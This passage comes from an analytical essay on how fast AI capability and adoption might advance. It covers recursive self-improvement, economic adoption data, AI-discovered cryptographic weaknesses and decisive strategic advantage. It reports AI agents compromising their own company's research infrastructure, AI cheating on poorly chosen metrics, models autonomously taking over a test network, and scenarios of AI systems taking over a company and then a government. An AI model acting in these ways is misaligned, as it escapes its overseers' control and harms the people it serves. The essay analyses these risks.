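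In September 2026 Narayanan described a chain that starts with delegating tasks to AI and ends with an intelligence explosion, and argued that no step guarantees the next. Definitions from the economists Cunningham and colleagues help show where the gaps are. The economists distinguish a feedback loop, which AI has had for a long time, from the point at which AI can do research as well and as cheaply as people. Even after that point, companies might keep their human researchers for a while because of regulation or slow adoption. Self-sustaining acceleration is a further condition, and an explosion, in which capability would approach infinity in a finite time, is stronger still.

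On this scale, Anthropic in October 2026 had a strong feedback loop but hadn't automated research. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described early "signs of life". Narayanan is right that each step needs its own evidence. But the whole sequence can be quite likely even if no step is guaranteed, and METR's findings make the early steps look more likely than they did in September.

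### Patel's argument from mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to be more sceptical, and for about a year and a half he argued that current models were bad at learning on the job. Their progress in mathematics did a lot to change his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By the autumn of 2026, one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

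The philosopher Toby Ord objects that although AI is beginning to automate proof, there is little evidence it can ask powerful questions or find new fields of enquiry. Patel replies that AI solved the Millennium problem without those abilities. He also thinks they matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, and settling conjectures is only part of that. An AI company mostly wants a recipe that trains a better model, even if nobody can explain why the recipe works.

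Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. He draws on conversations with Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher who thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because many of them had already seen the value of its main component. AI is now good at this kind of work in mathematics, where it connects known ideas and works through the combinations.

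Patel also cites the companies' own figures. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. These figures show very rapid adoption inside the companies, but spending on agents doesn't measure research output, and the work Claude leads may not be the hardest part.

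Patel (2026) wrote a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answering a reader who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like an explosion. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but argued that being very good at one narrow job, AI research, would be enough to cause one, because better learning algorithms help everywhere. For example, researchers first built the transformer to translate text, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

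Cindy Wu raised a harder objection. She wrote that most of the work in AI research is deciding what to measure, and that AI will find ways to cheat on a badly chosen measure. Patel offered some measures he thinks are general enough, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also defended the idea that AI can improve its own data. In a study, he and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, found that better data explained more of the progress since 2019 in the first stage of training than better architectures did. The improvements came mainly from filtering data and generating it artificially, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in any other field.

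Patel's argument is more persuasive about ideas than about experiments. A computer can check a proof with little computation, but testing a promising change to a training recipe may need a large and expensive run, and a change that works on a small model can fail on a big one. Christiano's forecast relies partly on the same comparison with mathematics and has the same weakness. Results in mathematics show that AI can quickly work through a stock of well-defined problems, but not how long waiting for scarce chips would delay AI research.

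### A smooth average and a sudden ability

Most of the evidence so far concerns averages, such as a score that combines many tests. An average can rise steadily while one ability appears suddenly. If an index gives equal weight to a hundred abilities, and one of them goes from never working to always working, the index rises by only one percentage point.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported such a case in December 2026. It had built a simulated company network and hardened it, leaving no deliberate way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never took over the network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The conditions favoured the attackers, since the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra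 access at the start. Even so, no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

Steady improvement could produce a result like this. Imagine that a break-in takes fifty steps and that one mistake ruins it:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all fifty |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Someone who measured only single steps would see a good system getting slightly better. Someone who measured only break-ins would see the ability appear from nowhere. (Real attackers can often recover from a mistake, so this exaggerates the effect.)

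Both would be right, and the company that owns the network cares about the break-ins. So the steady index at Google DeepMind doesn't rule out sudden dangerous abilities, and the network test doesn't show that AI research is about to speed up suddenly. But the same arithmetic might apply to research. If a useful project takes fifty steps and AI now gets 95% of them right, the rejected CRUX papers and the useless test designs could give very little warning before AI starts to succeed.

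### The next doubling

A doubling in the pace of AI progress fits both sides' views. Sceptics can call it a one-off gain from a very good tool, like the gain from the first compilers or search engines, while those who expect an explosion can call it the start of a curve that keeps getting steeper. The two sides disagree about what happens next. If the loop sustains itself, progress should reach three or four times the old pace without faster growth in chips or staff; otherwise, the pace should level off or fall back.

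Test scores alone probably can't show which of these is happening. The existing data are consistent with anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and Anthropic's tests are getting too easy to distinguish well between its best models. A better measure is how much computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed standard. For the standard of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms had cut this 700-fold by 2026, halving it about every nine months. If the halving time inside a leading company fell to six months and then to four, while its experiments used no more chips than the old trend would predict, that would be very strong evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. If the halving time stayed about the same for a couple of years while AI took over most of the research, Naam would look right, and the forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher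 in 2027 would look badly wrong.

AI companies could publish most of the data needed to tell whether automating AI research would produce a sudden jump. Cunningham and colleagues ask them for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, the split of research spending among people, data and chips, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. METR saw some of this information at Anthropic but could not publish it.

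Waiting for certainty could leave little time to respond if r is high. If r = 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the first three doublings take about thirteen months and make the software eight times as good. An observer who waited for all three before accepting that the doublings were getting shorter would then have less than seven months before the software was a thousand times as good as at the start, unless a bottleneck slowed progress.

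## How fast new capabilities change society

Even if automated research produced far better AI within a year, society might take decades to change. People who expect a long delay point out that earlier technologies, such as the electric motor, transformed the world slowly. Most historical cases fit this pattern, but there are a few exceptions, and AI has some advantages that the electric motor lacked.

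### Motors in steam-age factories

Thomas Edison built generating stations in New York and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machines within about two years. Yet according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900. Their share passed 50% around 1920 and reached nearly 80% by 1929.

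The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), written when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. According to an article on the History News Network, a steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts running at the same speed, so builders stacked the floors around it. Many owners who first tried electricity replaced the big engine with a big motor and kept the belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

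The larger gains came when each machine had its own electric motor. Factory owners could then build on one floor, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) traces this change from 1880 to 1930 and concludes that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same capital and labour.

Owners had sensible reasons to wait. Their steam engines still worked, electricity was expensive at first, and few architects knew how to design the new kind of factory. Fast-growing industries that needed new buildings anyway tended to switch first. The gains came late but quickly. Yearly growth in manufacturing productivity rose by five percentage points between the 1910s and the 1920s, and David calculated that the growth in motor capacity could account for about half of that rise. An economist in 1915 who extrapolated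 from the previous thirty years of disappointing results would have badly underestimated the next fifteen.

### An industrial revolution without a take-off

The Industrial Revolution used to look much more sudden than it does now. In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), the economist W. W. Rostow dated Britain's "take-off" to 1783–1802. He thought that during a take-off, investment rises from 5% or less of national income to more than 10% within a decade or two, after which growth becomes normal.

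Later estimates removed most of the jump. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley found that earlier work had given too much weight to cotton, which was growing very fast but made up under 3% of British industry in 1770. The table compares Crafts's estimates of yearly growth in income per person with older ones by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole.

| Period | Deane and Cole | Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
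| 1800–1830 | 1.6% | 0.5% |

Income per person roughly doubled over the seventy years according to the older figures, but rose by about a quarter according to Crafts's. Investment did double as a share of income, but this took about seventy years.

Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in 1992 that national totals miss much of what was new, such as changes in how firms organised work and the heavy use of women's and children's labour. Britain changed more than its growth rate suggests. The share of men working in agriculture fell from about half in 1760 to under a third in 1840. About 240,000 people in Britain wove cotton by hand around 1820, but power looms had reduced that number to fewer than 50,000 by 1850.

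Even if AI leaves no visible break in the growth figures, it may have changed society a great deal, and the change may be hard to reverse. Change that is gradual in one country can also be quite sudden for another. British industry had been growing for generations before the Opium War of 1839–42, when steam-powered gunboats helped Britain defeat China, which had many times its population.

Nobody can name a year in which the outcome of the Industrial Revolution was decided. This supports the claim that a transformation can be enormous without having a decisive moment, though the Industrial Revolution is weak evidence that gradual transformations are safe.

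### How often technologies jump

Two famous examples can't show what is normal. For a broader survey, *Discontinuous progress in history* (AI Impacts, 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers extended each trend forward and calculated how many years of ordinary progress a new record represented. They found ten events that clearly produced more than a century of progress at once, and another 53 with smaller or less certain jumps.

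Large, clear jumps occurred about once per thousand years of each trend. At that rate, a single trend has about a 3% chance of a large jump in thirty years (1 − 0.999³⁰). The figure for a typical technology is probably lower, because AI Impacts chose many of its trends after people had suggested that they contained a jump. But AI involves many abilities. If a hundred of them improved independently, each with that 3% chance, the chance that at least one would make a large jump in thirty years would be about 95% (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰).

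Jumps in technology have often had little immediate effect on society. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, carried messages far faster than ships could, but it failed within weeks, and lasting service began only in 1866. The George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record span in 1931, but this mattered mostly to people crossing the Hudson. Nuclear weapons are a major exception, because their effect didn't depend on commercial adoption.

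### Trying AI and depending on it

Individuals have adopted AI far faster than factories adopted motors. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that the number had reached 1.2 billion. Alphabet said a month later that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users.

Businesses are moving more slowly. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. The figure then jumped to about 18% when the Bureau broadened its question from AI used in producing goods and services to AI used in any business function, so joining the two series would show a surge in adoption that came from the new wording.

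Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that, under the new wording, the share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early autumn 2026. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach half of all businesses in late 2029. Large firms use AI more. Willison (2026) charted the October data in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* and found a recent average of 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees, compared with 23.8% among those with 20 to 49.

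Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms were actively using AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026), by Federal Reserve staff, similarly found that adoption by American firms was growing rapidly but that most used AI lightly or not at all.

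These numbers measure different things, so comparing them with the spread of electricity can be misleading. A firm counts as an AI user if one employee drafts a letter with a chatbot. The 5% figure for motors in 1900 was their share of all the power that drove machines, so it measures how much factories depended on electricity.

| | Electricity in American factories | AI in firms |
|---|---|---|
| Trying it | One motor, or a few lights, in a steam-powered building | 24.6% of US businesses had used AI in the past two weeks |
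| Depending on it | Motors supplied about half of the drive power around 1920 | Executives used it for about 1.5 hours a week |
| Reorganising around it | Single-storey factories with a motor on each machine | Perhaps one firm in ten has learned to gain a lot from it |

The last estimate comes from Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist. In July he divided firms into three groups, as 冯 (2026) reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* for the Chinese outlet Yicai. Most firms haven't used AI on a large scale. Some have hired people to work out how to use it and have become less productive for now. Perhaps 10% have learned how to use it and have gained a lot.

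Gains from AI can almost disappear from the national figures when some firms become more productive while others lose productivity experimenting. Suppose a tenth of firms, by size, become 10% more productive, three tenths become 3% less productive while they experiment, and the rest don't change. Average productivity then rises by 1% − 0.9%, or 0.1%. If the experimenters later caught up with the leaders, the average would be 4% above where it started, even if AI hadn't improved.

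In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), Furman argues that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the 35 people at the White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it. He distinguishes reproducing old work from deciding what new work to do. People generally reacted negatively to his remark about replacing staff with AI, including former colleagues, and no White House has tried it. If he is right, AI is already good enough to reproduce most of the old work with fewer staff, and the remaining obstacles are within the office.

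### Output, productivity and young workers

AI has affected the economy so far mainly through spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used a model that the Federal Reserve uses to estimate the effect of the surge in data-centre investment. The surge had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, but Furman assumed that three quarters of it was spent on imports, so he estimated that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the accompanying stock-market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. He left productivity out of the calculation and called the signs of a productivity gain "debatable and not large".

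He was slightly more optimistic when speaking to Yicai. He thought AI might have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, and expected productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same outlet that he saw no AI miracle in the data. Carollo and colleagues also think most of the recent improvement in American productivity growth began too early for generative AI to explain it.

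Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expect it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. Those effects would be modest for a technology that some forecasters expect to automate all white-collar work by then, but executives have no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do in 2029.

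The clearest evidence of disruption concerns people starting their careers. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI* (2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure, so something other than AI must explain at least part of the decline.

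The French and American results fit together fairly well. A firm that isn't sure how much work AI will do can leave a junior post empty long before it is ready to dismiss anyone or redesign a department. Youth hiring would therefore be one of the first numbers to fall, and total employment one of the last. But youth hiring could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, since many technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and have been correcting that since.

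*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) offers another reason why jobs have held up. The executives surveyed reported gains mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. A firm that uses AI to sell more may not need fewer people, at least for a while.

Overall, the economic evidence favours the sceptics up to late 2026. It's much less useful for predicting what happens if AI improves a great deal, because no economy has yet had AI that can do most office work unaided.

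### Can AI do the work of adoption?

The best reason to doubt that AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies is that it might be able to redesign the offices that adopt it, which electricity could not do for factories. Much of the work of adoption is intellectual. Someone has to study how a firm operates, connect the AI to its old software, write the new procedures, train the staff and check the results. AI that could do all this would remove part of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to last for decades.

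AI also spreads through infrastructure that already exists. A new model reaches a billion people through phones they own, and they can instruct it in ordinary language. Scott Alexander, replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, added that many professionals have taken up chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. A hospital's official policy may therefore be years behind what its doctors do.

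Sceptics answer that the slowest steps aren't intellectual work. A trial that tests whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, however clever the drug's designer. Legislatures have to agree on who pays when an AI system makes a costly mistake. People also need time to trust something new with their money or their children, and better advice may not speed this up much.

A simple calculation shows how both sides could be partly right. Suppose that a company needs ten years to adopt AI properly, that AI could do six years of that work ten times faster, and that the other four years go to approvals, trials and winning people's trust. Adoption would then take 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 years, and even infinitely fast AI would only cut it to four. Adoption in this example is more than twice as fast as the historical pattern suggests, but it still takes years.

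Some firms may avoid the slow four years, however. David's history suggests that new factories gained from electricity before old ones did, because they had no old equipment to remove. A company founded in 2027 could design itself around AI from the start and take customers from older rivals. This would work well in advertising or software, but much less well in medicine or banking, where a new company needs the same licences as an old one. A country with looser rules might also attract firms that don't want to wait. The historical pattern of slow adoption probably applies best to regulated and physical work, and least to work that a newcomer can sell over the internet.

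*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a large survey of AI researchers that seems at first to support a very long delay between capability and adoption. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. The report treats the second milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would mean that adoption takes 69 years.

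The survey told people to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. One question asked about tasks and the other about occupations, but machines that could do every task more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too. Most of the 69-year gap between the answers therefore seems to come from the wording. The survey is good evidence that researchers' answers depend heavily on a question's wording, but it provides almost no evidence about how long adoption takes.

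### Harm without adoption

These delays don't protect people from a technology that others use against them. Cryptography provided an example in December 2026. Encryption protects bank transfers, medical records and software updates, and much of it relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If someone finds a faster method, everyone who relies on that encryption is exposed, including people who have never used AI.

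On 2 December, the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, and two other federal offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use". They judged that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but called for the country to upgrade its digital infrastructure quickly. British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also called for faster replacement of existing cryptography, according to *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026).

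Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods.

Nobody has said publicly which standards are affected. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that the companies and the government also haven't said whether the discoveries weaken those standards or crack them completely. Soghoian (2026) collects the speculation in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the secret may be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable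 source had told him one such curve was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from other people.

The difference in meaning is large. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve needs about 2¹²⁸ steps. The table shows how long the attack would take on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second, along with invented figures for improved attacks.

| Steps needed | Time |
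|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | about 10 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | about 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁵ | a little over a year |
| 2⁷⁰ | about 20 minutes |

Cryptographers would call the second row a break because the attack has become more than 200 million times easier, but nobody's bank account would be in danger. The worry is that a further discovery might take attackers from the second row to the fourth. Outsiders can't tell which row is closest to the truth.

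Post-quantum cryptography is available as a replacement. It relies on different mathematics, which its designers expect to withstand future quantum computers. The US standards body, NIST (2026), said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the change. An executive order in June had set deadlines. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the most important systems must switch their keys by 2030 and their digital signatures by 2031, and that federal agencies have until 2035 to finish. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027.

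Even a fast replacement of the old encryption can't protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. If a record has to stay secret for ten years and its owner uses the old encryption until 2030, that encryption has to hold until 2040. If the owner switches in mid-2027, it only has to hold until mid-2037.

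Both sides can learn from this. The discoveries mattered before either company had released the models, so watching how customers use AI would have given no warning, just as it gave none before the test attacks of summer 2026. Governments and companies responded within days of the announcement, much faster than one would expect from the diffusion argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, takes the news as a reminder that AI will gain abilities in ways people didn't anticipate.

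The sceptics' faith in resilience also looks more justified than it might have. NIST began choosing post-quantum standards in 2016 and published the first three in 2024. It was preparing for quantum computers, and it was partly luck that this slow institutional work was done early enough to help against a different threat. If AI had found the same weaknesses in 2015, defenders would have had no agreed replacement to adopt quickly.

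Soghoian fears that rushed repairs would take important systems down, like a Y2K upgrade done without the years of planning and testing. The mathematics behind the new encryption is also within AI's reach. At the end of November, Anthropic published separate theoretical results on the lattice problems behind some of the new standards. Outside cryptographers saw no threat to systems in use, but Matishak and Martin quote Anthropic as saying that the results "lower our long-term confidence" in one family of these standards. Defenders may have to replace their encryption again sooner than they would like.

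So far nobody has reported damage from the unpublished weaknesses. The case is evidence that AI can put all of society at risk without being widely used, and that an organised response can start quickly. Whether the response finishes in time depends on how soon someone less scrupulous discovers the same mathematics.

### What to measure

Data from the next few years should help distinguish between the views, though not every statistic will. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) suggest watching whether productivity grows faster in sectors with high exposure to AI than in other sectors. As of mid-2026, the trends had been fairly consistent.

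| Measure | If adoption stays slow | If AI speeds up adoption |
|---|---|---|
| US productivity growth | About 2.5% a year, as Furman expects | Several times that, perhaps approaching 10% |
| Gap between more and less exposed sectors | Little change | Widens for several years running |
| Use inside firms | A few hours per person each week | AI carries out whole processes with little supervision |
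| Competition | Established firms absorb AI | Very small new firms take large markets |

The productivity forecasts would be easy to tell apart after five years. Growth of 2.5% a year would raise productivity by 13%, while growth of 10% a year would raise it by 61%. The number of firms that have tried AI is much less informative, because both views now predict that it will keep rising.

The risk of sudden harm needs different measurements. One is how long most affected systems take to replace a faulty part after a serious weakness is discovered. By the end of 2027 it should be clear whether hospitals, power companies and banks moved as quickly as the AI companies promised to, or whether old hardware slowed them down. Another is how long someone with fewer scruples takes to acquire a dangerous ability after a leading company finds it. If the second period is regularly shorter than the first,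 slow adoption elsewhere in the economy is little reassurance.

Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on which developments would force a rethink, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks without help, or doing more than half of AI research. They think yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. The first estimate of American productivity for 2027 will appear in early 2028, after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher.

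## Candidate turning points that depend on fast takeoff

People who propose a turning point for AI often leave out the conditions that would make it one. Four questions help to find them:

1. Does AI capability have to jump?
2. Does one actor's lead have to last?
3. Could people undo the result ten years later?
4. Is there an identifiable decision, and who makes it?

A candidate that needs a jump or a lasting lead depends on fast takeoff, because slow progress gives rivals time to catch up. If people could undo the result within ten years, the event was an upheaval without lock-in. A turning point that nobody decides on may still be real, but there is no decision-maker to warn about it. (Ten years is an arbitrary period, but it allows for a couple of changes of government and gives competitors time to copy almost anything.)

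The table applies the questions to four popular candidates. Automation of AI research has two rows, one for its strong version and one for its weak version.

| Candidate | Jump needed? | Lasting lead needed? | Could people undo it? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared arrival of AGI | Yes | No | Yes | Anyone whose declaration has legal or commercial force |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Not quite, but progress must be very fast | Yes | Probably not, once the holder uses it | The leading company or state |
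| Command of the first superintelligence | Yes | Yes, until the commander has acted | Probably not | Whoever the system obeys, if it obeys anyone |
| Automated AI research with a runaway loop | Yes | No | Probably not | The company's leaders |
| Automated AI research without human checks | No | No | Yes at first, but less easily each year | The company's leaders, or nobody in particular |

### The declared arrival of AGI

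According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Jensen Huang announced on X in September 2026, after OpenAI released its newest model, that AGI had arrived. Huang runs the chip maker Nvidia, so he had a commercial reason to say so. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from the same month, makes a more modest claim. It describes the company's system as an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and gives March 2028 as the target for an automated researcher.

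No government or large employer seems to have changed its plans because of Huang's post. In a fast takeoff, the date of AGI would matter a lot because far more capable systems would follow within months, but the announcement would still only describe what was happening. In a slow takeoff, the systems just before and just after the announcement would be nearly the same.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference in July that no milestone in a company's lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. He added that his framework holds unless some discontinuity arrives, for instance through recursive self-improvement. So he also thinks any exception would come from a process inside the companies, not from a declaration.

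If takeoff is slow, declaring that AGI has arrived can still have legal effects, as it could under OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft. But a legislature could amend a law that mentioned AGI as easily as the two companies rewrote their contract. A government that dismissed its experts because it believed AGI had arrived would find that decision harder to reverse. The damage would still come from the belief, which people can hold whether or not anyone has built AGI.

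### Six months or sixty

A decisive strategic advantage is a better candidate, because its holder could stop anyone who tried to undo the result. But it is hard to work out how long a lead someone would need to gain one.

Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If both companies speed up tenfold and the leader stays six calendar months ahead, its lead grows to sixty months of progress at the old rate. That is the gap between the AI of December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT, and the AI of December 2026. Even at the pace of 2026, a lead of several months matters in hacking. A rival eight months behind the models that beat the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network would only just have beaten the institute's easy one.

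Daniel Kokotajlo made an argument of this kind in 2019, six years before *AI 2027*. He assumed a soft takeoff, which he described as the Industrial Revolution running ten to a hundred times faster, and argued that one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage:

- Since industrialisation, a thirty-year lead in technology has probably been enough to defeat everybody else. Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910.
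- If progress runs ten to a hundred times faster, the necessary lead shrinks from thirty years to somewhere between three years and four months.
- Leads of that length are fairly common, and a company that hoards its ideas might keep one for several years, because spying and leaking wouldn't speed up as much as research.

He put the chance that some project would be able to take over the world in such a takeoff at 30% or more.

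In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. He still believed the first two steps but said that in the third he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a company needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

He explains this with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Companies that speed up through their own secret research are like these cars. Public discoveries are like a strong wind that pushes both cars at once, so the distance grows only slightly and the gap in time shrinks sharply. The table shows the two extremes for a six-month lead and a tenfold speed-up.

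| Situation | Lead in progress, at the old rate | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's present position |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company has sped up | 6 months | 6 months |
| Each speeds up when its own research reaches a certain point | 60 months | 6 months |
| A public discovery speeds both up on the same day | 6 months | about 18 days |

The sixty-month figure is therefore right only if the leader keeps most of its progress to itself. Kokotajlo thought a single company would probably get a decisive strategic advantage if it was doing 30% of the strategically relevant research when a takeoff of several years began. He didn't calculate the 30% figure, and it is hard to know how seriously to take it.

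### How long leads last

Sceptics expect much of AI progress to remain public. *AGI is not a milestone* estimated in May 2025 that Chinese companies were at most 6–12 months behind the leading American ones. It argued that the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised people earlier that year because they underestimated how fast abilities spread. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and still some months behind the leading American models.

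Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a lead of a few months would be critical. In their view, China's real handicap was trailing the United States in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training. That is a good answer if the contest is about economic growth at roughly the present pace.

However, a steady lag is ambiguous evidence, because it means that followers keep pace without closing the gap. If Chinese companies stayed six months behind while research everywhere became ten times faster, they would be in the second row of the table, with the equivalent of five years of research at the earlier pace to make up.

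Leading companies do try to keep their methods secret. Willison (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic describes its "compute multipliers", improvements that let it train the same model with less computing power. With a multiplier of 4, a model that would have needed 100 units of computing power needs only 25, and with two such multipliers it needs about 6. Better algorithms have been halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every nine months, so a single secret multiplier of 4 equals about eighteen months of ordinary progress in algorithms. Anthropic calls this advantage hard to replicate and expects Claude to discover multipliers entirely by itself one day. However, any company has reason to want investors and rivals to believe its secrets are hard to replicate, and Anthropic's rivals presumably have multipliers of their own.

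Christiano objected to Kokotajlo in 2019 that a project that hoards its innovations should grow more slowly than projects that trade them, because every project needs chips, energy and money from the rest of the economy. AI companies have partly escaped this problem by selling access to their models without revealing how they made them. A rival can still learn from the outputs it buys by training its own model on them, a technique called distillation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model partly to prevent this.

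Theft, which worried Christiano when he spoke to Patel, could end a lead much faster. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still needed four more years to make a bomb because it had to build the reactors and factories. A trained model is a set of files, and a thief with enough chips could run it almost at once. Threats can also come from inside a company. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

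Computing power would be harder to steal. Pachocki thinks important advances in algorithms tend to come from people with access to a lot of it. OpenAI's heaviest users of agents each run up $7,000 a day at customer prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to $1.75 million per person, which few universities could afford for even one researcher. If computing power stays this concentrated, a company could keep its lead long after its ideas have spread. Pachocki warns of a world where a few people operating a large computer can do what used to take thousands of experts.

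Slow takeoff removes most of this danger from companies. Kokotajlo himself estimates that conquest at the speed of the industrial age takes a lead of about thirty years, which is sixty times as long as six months. Britain tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country and failed.

Two possibilities remain. Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major power, unlike a company, might pull far enough ahead of the others to win a war easily. Kokotajlo also imagined a company taking over the United States government from inside, rather than by war, through lobbying and activism that AI had made much more effective. This would probably happen after the company's own AI systems had taken over the company. The company would need an advantage over legislators and officials, who may adopt AI slowly, and the takeover could work even if rival companies were only weeks behind.

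### Command of the first superintelligence

The people who controlled the world's only superintelligence might not need any other advantage, but how much that control matters depends on how soon someone else has a second one. According to a reconstruction in *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of informal research notes, Christiano doubts that the first system would dominate because the runners-up would have AI nearly as capable and could fight back fairly well.

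Anthropic and OpenAI separately found cryptographic weaknesses, which is a small piece of evidence that two companies might also reach superintelligence at about the same time. But nobody outside the companies knows how many weeks apart the discoveries were, and in a fast takeoff a few weeks might be enough for the first system to disable its competitors.

Whether the first system stands alone also depends on what its owner does with it. Willison (2026) quotes a proposal from Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, for anyone who wants to slow recursive self-improvement. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, and everybody else would get access to it. The frontier would then stop advancing, because the only people allowed to push on it would be those who were behind. Howard complains that Anthropic has done the opposite by using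 its top model for its own frontier research, so that the imbalance of power grows. (He doesn't actually want a slowdown, and would rather open up self-improvement to everyone.)

The wide access Howard proposes would also give dangerous abilities to anyone who wants them. In September 2026, Wallstreetcn reported that OpenAI was limiting the release of GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking abilities, and that Anthropic was keeping its Mythos model from the public for similar reasons. These precautions were sensible, but they also meant that for a while the strongest systems mainly served the companies that owned them. A more capable model would give its owner a stronger reason to restrict access.

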